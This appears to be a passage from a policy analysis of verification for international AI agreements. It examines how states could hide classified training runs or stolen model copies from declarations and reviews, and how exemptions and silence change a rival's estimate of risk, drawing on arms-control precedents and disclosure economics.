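| Interviews | Questioning researchers and officials | No |
| International search warrants | Searching buildings, files and computers | No |
| Leadership emphasis | Leaders publicly tell staff to refuse and report secret work | No |
| Lie detection | Polygraphs, or better methods if researchers develop them | No |
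| Sting operations | Investigators pose as recruiters or chip buyers | Rarely, because acting in another country raises questions of sovereignty |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects, and considers secret data centers the hardest challenge. Some other options are weak. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, and a leader who ordered a secret program could still publicly condemn such programs.

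Developing a new AI method may take too little computing power for outsiders to detect. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers had created about half of the methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that size. A classified team could therefore invent a better training method without leaving physical signs that a satellite or utility would record.

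The team would have more trouble proving that the method worked. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster. If they used a declared one, reviewers with access to its training code could look for methods that nobody had published or reported. Scher considers this one of the most valuable checks in the catalog, but it would require far more disclosure than the reference case and would miss a run on a secret cluster.

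Automation could make secret projects harder to find. Today a frontier project needs skilled people, who can be interviewed or have second thoughts. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need few researchers, so fewer people could reveal it.

### Why the cluster that matters keeps getting smaller

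Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, and one widely used estimate is that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, at this rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Chips also improve. The computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and computing power per watt by about 1.6.

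At these rates, the reference model, which needs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today, would need about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. Training it in a month would then take about 1,100 H100s instead of 10,000. With chips two years more efficient, the cluster's power draw would fall from 10 megawatts to a little over 0.4. Satellites would usually find today's cluster but would probably miss the later one. The later run would also fall below the declaration threshold unless the parties had lowered it by then.

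The rates are averages from past years, and progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, may have cut the compute required by a factor of seven. Scher and Thiergart warn that AI could speed up the research further. As training across slow network connections improves, reviewers may also have to worry about small clusters that could work together on one training run.

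The same progress also helps whoever has the most chips, so a company with 100,000 chips will probably stay ahead of a hidden cluster with 1,000. A rival that mainly fears falling behind can therefore keep watching the largest sites. But if it fears a particular ability, such as finding flaws in military software, a secret model that reaches that level two years after the leaders is still dangerous. Searching for large buildings would then give less protection every year.

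### A copy leaves even less to find

All these methods are meant to detect the building of a model, or the people and machines involved. Classified users most commonly get a finished model from a company, which doesn't require them to build anything.

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fit on a portable drive, and a single server with eight H100s has enough memory to run the model. Installing it on a secret network requires no new training run or building and hardly any more electricity, and the company's declaration of the original training run stays correct and complete.

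The people who arranged the transfer would know about it, and the company would have a contract and delivery records, but the reference case would not require any of them to report it. Outsiders might learn of it only through an announcement or a public dispute, as they did with Claude at the Pentagon.

If a foreign state stole the model, even the developer might not know. Scher doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced government, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that stopping one would take a level of security never seen before. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping each advanced model in a few closely guarded data centers, so that inspectors could monitor every copy in use. They cite research suggesting that defenses strong enough to resist the most capable states could take many years to develop.

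Further training of the copy would be almost as hard to spot. A run of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would take about three days on 1,000 H100s, a cluster that satellites would usually miss. The declaration of the original run is still useful to a rival. If a company reports that it finished a model in March, the rival's generals can assume in their planning that the army will soon have a copy, though they will not know what the army has trained it to do.

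## What is self-reporting worth if the most dangerous work is left out?

A state can tell a rival that a company has finished a new model and still leave out the copy that an intelligence agency later trained on secret data. Arms control researchers disagree about whether such a partial warning is worth having. Its value depends largely on what readers conclude when a state leaves something blank, a question economists have studied for decades.

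### Useful, empty or harmful

Daley makes a modest case for partial reporting. Mutual warning could spare both sides the cost of an emergency program to answer a surprise. But Daley writes that reviewers have "information, not a warning" if they discover a run only after the state has trained and copied the model.

Other supporters start from confidence-building measures. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) recommended them for military AI when it saw routine adoption of the technology rather than an arms race. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control and points to confidence-building measures as an alternative. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* adds that they can lower the risk without stopping anyone from using AI. SIPRI (2025), the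 Stockholm peace research institute, goes further and proposes investing in an oversight body that works with information.

*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Miotto, who works at the OSCE, expects states to refuse inspections of their AI software and to keep its weaknesses secret. But they might still exchange information about budgets, research, doctrine and the equipment that carries AI. If a country stationed drones with AI navigation near its border, its neighbors would care more about why the drones were there than about how well the software worked. OSCE states set a precedent in cyber security by adopting 16 voluntary measures between 2013 and 2016, including exchanges of doctrine and reports of software flaws.

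Miotto's argument is good for equipment that neighbors can see, but weaker for a model on a classified server, because neighbors would see nothing at the border to ask about.

The view that partial reporting is worthless is usually part of a broader argument. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, finds traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI. It proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

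Baker and colleagues, who are fairly hopeful about verification, give the best argument for this view. They point out that a state needs to get past only one check, so it will choose the one least likely to catch it. An agreement's chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly that of its weakest part. Close inspection of company clusters adds little if a government can do the same work on a military cluster that nobody inspects. Baker and colleagues allow for one exception, when the easiest place to hide is impractical to use. A government whose best chips and engineers are all in private companies might have to break the agreement there and risk being caught.

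Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI agreements are harmful. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They expect American courts and agencies to make American companies obey any AI treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party ensures that Chinese companies can ignore it. They add that China would gain from slowing everyone down because it is behind in models and hardware. They cite German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet cheating during the Cold War as precedents. They want the United States to deny China chips and chipmaking tools unilaterally.

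Much of this argument concerns limits on AI, but the reference case sets none, and a duty to report a training run doesn't slow it down. By Dodge and Hochberg's own account, the other powers knew Germany was violating the Versailles treaty and lacked the will to act, so better reporting would not have helped. China's refusal to sign the military AI declarations in Seoul and A Coruña also fits poorly with their claim that Beijing is eager for AI arms control.

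Their point about unequal openness does apply to reporting. A company that filed a false declaration would have to keep its employees, its auditors and the press quiet, which would be harder in the United States than in China. American declarations would probably be more complete as a result, and China would learn more than it revealed. That would hurt the United States if Beijing used the information to copy or sabotage American projects, but it could help if a better-informed Beijing saw less need to rush.

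The paperwork burden is a smaller objection. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year. Reporting would cost a small fraction of what the run costs.

### What silence tells a reader

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that people may reveal information even when nobody forces them to. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods on a scale of 1 to 5, can prove it at no cost, and want buyers to think it is high. If buyers assume that a silent seller's goods are average, a 3, then sellers with a 4 or a 5 will speak up. Buyers will realize that the silent sellers have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so the sellers with a 3 will speak up as well. The sellers with a 2 follow for the same reason, until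 only those with a 1 stay silent, a process economists call unraveling.

By this logic, a state with no secret program would open its data centers to avoid suspicion, and refusing would strongly suggest that a state had one. Nuclear inspectors already reason this way. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers can presume a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, and that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation.

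Unraveling depends on conditions that classified work does not meet. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarizes the two main exceptions. One occurs when proof is burdensome, because people whose news is only moderately good will then keep quiet. For a state, the burden includes whatever a rival could do with the information.

The other exception comes from Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, which asks why company managers withhold news that would not help a competitor. Investors often can't tell whether a manager has any news. A manager without news can't prove it, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with none. Investors still lower their valuation of a silent company, but by less than if they were sure it had bad news. *The Kind of Silence*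 (2022) describes the reduction as a weighted average of the two explanations, that the manager has no news or is hiding bad news.

An exemption for classified work has a similar effect. An honest state stays silent because it is legally allowed to rather than out of ignorance, but its silence still makes a dishonest state's silence harder to spot.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival's unlisted military data center houses a secret training program, and it asks the rival to explain the site. Suppose also that, without an exemption, one in ten honest states would refuse out of habit, and every state with a secret program would refuse. A refusal would then raise the government's estimate from 20 percent to 71 percent. If an exemption led half of the honest states to refuse, a refusal would raise it only to 33 percent. If all of them refused, the estimate would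 stay at 20 percent, and the government would learn nothing by asking.

Even without an exemption, readers may not be suspicious enough of omissions. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unraveling in a laboratory with 324 people. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

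Senders revealed a 4 or a 5 about 95 percent of the time, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. They benefited because receivers guessed too high when the number was withheld. Behavior matched the theory only when players swapped roles at random and learned the true number after every round.

Governments almost never get such quick feedback. Outsiders took years to confirm the hidden Soviet, Iraqi and Syrian weapons programs. Intelligence analysts, however, are professionally suspicious, and they have also overestimated weapons programs, as they did with Soviet missiles and with Iraq in 2003. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how legislators and the public might read a declaration than about how an intelligence agency would.

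### What a clean review does to the odds

Another invented example shows how an exemption can make a useful report misleading. A government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival runs a hidden AI program. The government's intelligence agencies would detect such a program 40 percent of the time, and would raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time if there were no program.

In a hypothetical group of 100 rivals in this position, 20 have a hidden program and 80 do not. The agencies catch eight of the 20 and miss 12. They wrongly accuse eight of the 80 and raise no alarm about the other 72. That leaves 84 rivals with no alarm, and 12 of them, or about 14 percent, have a hidden program.

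Now suppose that states file declarations and reviewers check them against chip records, which raises the detection rate to 70 percent.

| What the government relies on | Hidden programs missed, out of 20 | Rivals with no alarm | Chance of a hidden program after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence alone | 12 | 84 | 14 percent |
| Intelligence and checked declarations | 6 | 78 | 8 percent |
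| The same, with classified chips exempt from the check and the program running on them | 12 | 84 | 14 percent |

With the exemption, the government has a signed agreement, declarations and a review that found nothing wrong, but the risk is the same as it was without them. A reader who believes the risk has fallen to 8 percent has been misled, since the true figure is nearly twice as high. If a government would start an expensive program of its own only if the risk were above 10 percent, this error would lead it to wrongly decide against one.

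A state that wants to hide a program will put it on the exempt chips, as Baker and colleagues' reasoning about weak points predicts, so the risk after no alarm stays at 14 percent. The exemption would do less damage if states chose at random where to put their hidden programs. With half of the programs on exempt chips and half on chips that reviewers check, the average detection rate would be 55 percent and the risk after no alarm would be about 11 percent.

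Declarations also affect how seriously a government should take an alarm. With intelligence alone, the 100 rivals produce eight true alarms and eight false ones, so an alarm is right half the time. Adding checked declarations raises that to 64 percent if they cause no more false alarms, but they well might, since even honest states make accounting mistakes. If the false alarm rate rose from 10 to 30 percent, an alarm would be right only 37 percent of the time, less often than with intelligence alone.

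The result also depends on how the government uses its analysts. If it moved them to other work because of a clean review, and detection of hidden programs fell from 40 to 20 percent, the risk after no alarm would rise to 18 percent, and the agreement would have done harm. If reliable declarations from companies instead let the same analysts spend more time on military sites, and detection there rose to 50 percent, the risk would fall to about 12 percent. Company reporting would then have helped a little, even though the agreement exempted the classified work.

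The example also quantifies Dodge and Hochberg's complaint about unequal openness. If checks worked in the United States and failed in China, a clean review would leave Beijing with an 8 percent risk and Washington with a 14 percent risk. No government knows its own detection rate this precisely, because it can't count the programs it missed.

### Which uses would survive if governments took over the frontier?

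Declarations have uses besides exposing hidden programs. How long those uses last depends partly on who builds the best models. Public evidence still suggests that companies do, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that states will be involved in major future projects and may spend billions of dollars evading checks.

#### Coverage of commercial laboratories

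Belfield describes four things governments have asked AI companies for: notice of a frontier training run, details of security, reports on large data centers and foreign cloud customers, and the results of safety tests. Regulators can check these against one another, for example by comparing a company's published safety policy with what independent testers found, or its declared runs with usage reports from the data center. Belfield also cites a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not reply in time might be busy with a run the company had not reported.

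Regulators would have to watch only five to ten companies, so a missing entry would stand out. Before such rules, governments often learned of a new model at the same time as the public.

Reports from companies have gaps too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which covers models that developers use inside the company, warns that developers may not want to reveal stress-test results that show weak safeguards, and that disclosing details of their security could create new security problems. Companies are therefore likely to report the least about their most embarrassing problems.

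This use would mostly disappear if governments took over frontier AI development and kept it exempt from reporting. Companies could keep filing accurate reports, but on models that no longer led the field. Those reports would still help prevent crimes and accidents involving commercial AI, but they would be of little help in judging the balance of power between two states.

#### A baseline for spotting diverted chips and staff

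If declarations cover chips as well as training runs, reviewers can compare each declaration with the previous one. Suppose a company declares 100,000 H100s in March and 70,000 in September, with no record of a sale. Reviewers can ask what happened to the other 30,000, which could finish a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in under ten days. Declarations rarely list employees, but they show which companies and sites are doing frontier work, so analysts know where to watch for staff departures.

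The baseline would be most valuable while frontier work was moving into classified programs, because a government that took over chips and researchers would leave gaps where they used to be. After that, the baseline would go out of date. If a state declared a million chips, then bought another 500,000 each year and sent them all straight to classified programs, half of its chips would be missing from its declarations after two years. Reviewers could still estimate the undeclared half from manufacturers' records, as in the earlier chip-balance example, but only if they could get those records.

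#### Incident warnings

*Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief on military AI, calls for the United States and China to agree on how they would notify each other of incidents. Miotto also lists hotlines and agreements to share information about AI failures.

A state could send such a warning without having declared the model behind it. Suppose a classified program built to probe foreign networks malfunctioned and began to shut down parts of a rival's power grid. The state could tell the rival that the shutdowns were not an attack and explain how to stop them, without revealing how it had trained the model. It would have to admit that its software was inside the grid, but it might prefer that to retaliation.

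Even if the most advanced AI work were classified, governments would therefore still warn each other of some accidents, those that a rival would notice anyway and might misread. For much the same reason, Russia continued to give notice of missile tests after it suspended New START. A government would be much less likely to report an accident that stayed inside its own borders, as when Soviet officials blamed bad meat for the anthrax outbreak caused by the leak at Sverdlovsk.

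#### Legal grounds for questions

An agreement that requires a state to declare something also gives others the right to ask about it. In 2019 the IAEA drew up questions about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities in Iran, and it was still pursuing them six years later, according to IAEA (2025). It concluded that Iran had failed to declare material and activities at three sites that were part of an organized secret program until the early 2000s. It could not determine whether the material was still outside its supervision.

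The questions put a violation on the record, but only about two decades after the program ended, and the IAEA has far stronger powers than the reviewers in the reference case would. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers with doubts could first ask for clarification, then move to investigations, more intrusive checks, a temporary halt to a cluster, and partial penalties. A report-and-review agreement normally stops after the request for clarification.

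Whether this use survives depends on whether the agreement exempts classified runs, and hardly at all on who builds the best models. Under an exemption, the right to ask would not cover work inside military bases.

#### Working contacts

An agreement also brings officials and scientists together regularly. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, counted at least eight unofficial US-China dialogues on AI since 2022. These meetings helped the two sides agree on definitions and choose topics for official talks. Most participants had backgrounds in foreign policy or the military, and Camp and Bachman want more engineers and people from industry to take part.

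They also suggest that official talks should focus on military AI rather than commercial AI, partly because the Trump administration doesn't want to burden American companies. Most AI laws do the reverse, covering companies and exempting the armed forces. Talks focused on military AI would at least address what declarations leave out, but the two sides could discuss the subject in general without describing their own programs.

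Contacts would suffer less than any other use if frontier work were classified, since nobody has to declare anything to attend a meeting. They might become less informative, because researchers with security clearances can't speak freely to foreigners. Camp and Bachman see a role here for Sandia National Laboratories, the American nuclear weapons laboratory where they work. Its Cooperative Monitoring Center worked with Russian scientists on arms control in the 1990s. Camp and Bachman have an interest in recommending their own employer, but Sandia has staff who have experience discussing secret subjects with a rival.

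The results so far have been modest. According to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, many conversations about AI and international security are still about agreeing on terms and identifying concerns. That work has some practical use, since two states can't declare training runs to each other until they agree on what counts as one.

### When reporting helps, does nothing or misleads

Reporting helps when the duty to declare covers classified work in some form, even if only as a total, and when reviewers can check the figures against records that the declaring state doesn't control. It also has to be quick, because a training run may take only a month and a yearly declaration could arrive long after the model went into use. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training runs and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

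Few people who want strong assurance would rely on declarations alone. Scher and colleagues propose that governments find existing chips by combining mandatory reporting with supply-chain records, intelligence, power monitoring, challenge inspections, whistleblowers and other sources. Reporting adds most when these other sources are good, because reviewers can check declarations against them. A rival with no independent information can't tell a false declaration from a true one.

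When everyone knows that a state can easily move work to places reviewers don't check, reporting does nothing to reveal secret programs. The reports may still help with overseeing companies, but a sensible rival's estimate of the risk of a secret program won't change.

The same declarations mislead readers who forget about the exemption, even if no one lies. Reviewers might report that they found no violations, and a minister might tell parliament that the rival is complying with the agreement. Both statements would be true, because the agreement permits the secret work. Parliament might then cut the intelligence budget. Whether an exempted program makes reporting useless or harmful therefore depends more on the people who read the declaration than on the state that files it.

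An agreement can also mislead a government into being too suspicious. If reviewers publicize every small discrepancy and don't explain how often honest states make mistakes, a rival may mistake ordinary errors for cheating. Governments that fear this will want reviewers to raise discrepancies in private first, which makes it easier to hide a real violation.

### What an honest agreement would say about its own gaps

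The IAEA offers a partial model, because its yearly conclusions cover all nuclear material in some states and only declared material in others. It is even more cautious about states that have very little nuclear material and still use an older, less demanding version of their agreements. These states don't have to submit an initial report on all their nuclear material, and the agency's right to verify is suspended. The IAEA warns that its ability to reach a sound conclusion about them is "significantly affected".

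An AI agreement could copy this practice in its yearly review. Using the figures from the earlier chip-balance example, the review might state that:

- reviewers confirmed the location and declared use of 800,000 of the 1,000,000 chips that the state is known to have received
- the other 200,000 are exempt, and together could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about two weeks
- reviewers have reached no conclusion about work on the exempt chips
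- a hidden cluster of fewer than about 10,000 chips would probably escape notice

The third statement is the most important. It differs from saying that reviewers found no violation, which a reader could easily take to mean that somebody had checked.

Reviewers could publish their estimated detection and false alarm rates and let each government calculate the chance of a hidden program for itself. The review should not give a single figure for that chance, because governments start with different suspicions. With a 70 percent detection rate, a government that initially put the chance at 20 percent would lower it to 8 percent after a clean review, while one that started at 50 percent would lower it to 25 percent.

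Daley wants the parties to settle some of these figures before they sign. They would agree on how large an undeclared run the system must be able to detect, and how reliably and quickly it must do so. A panel whose members both sides trusted would test the methods, keep the details secret and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty.

Doing this early matters politically because opponents can use any admitted gap to attack the whole agreement. Daley's example is the long argument over a ban on underground nuclear tests. A country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice or how easily others would notice the digging. Opponents of a ban assumed the method would work well, supporters stressed its difficulty, and the science did not settle which standard of proof was right.

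Publishing the gaps could also help a cheating government decide where to hide violations, which is a good reason to keep some details confidential, such as which sensors missed which test sites. That risk doesn't justify keeping an exemption secret, because both governments negotiated it and already know where reviewers may not look.
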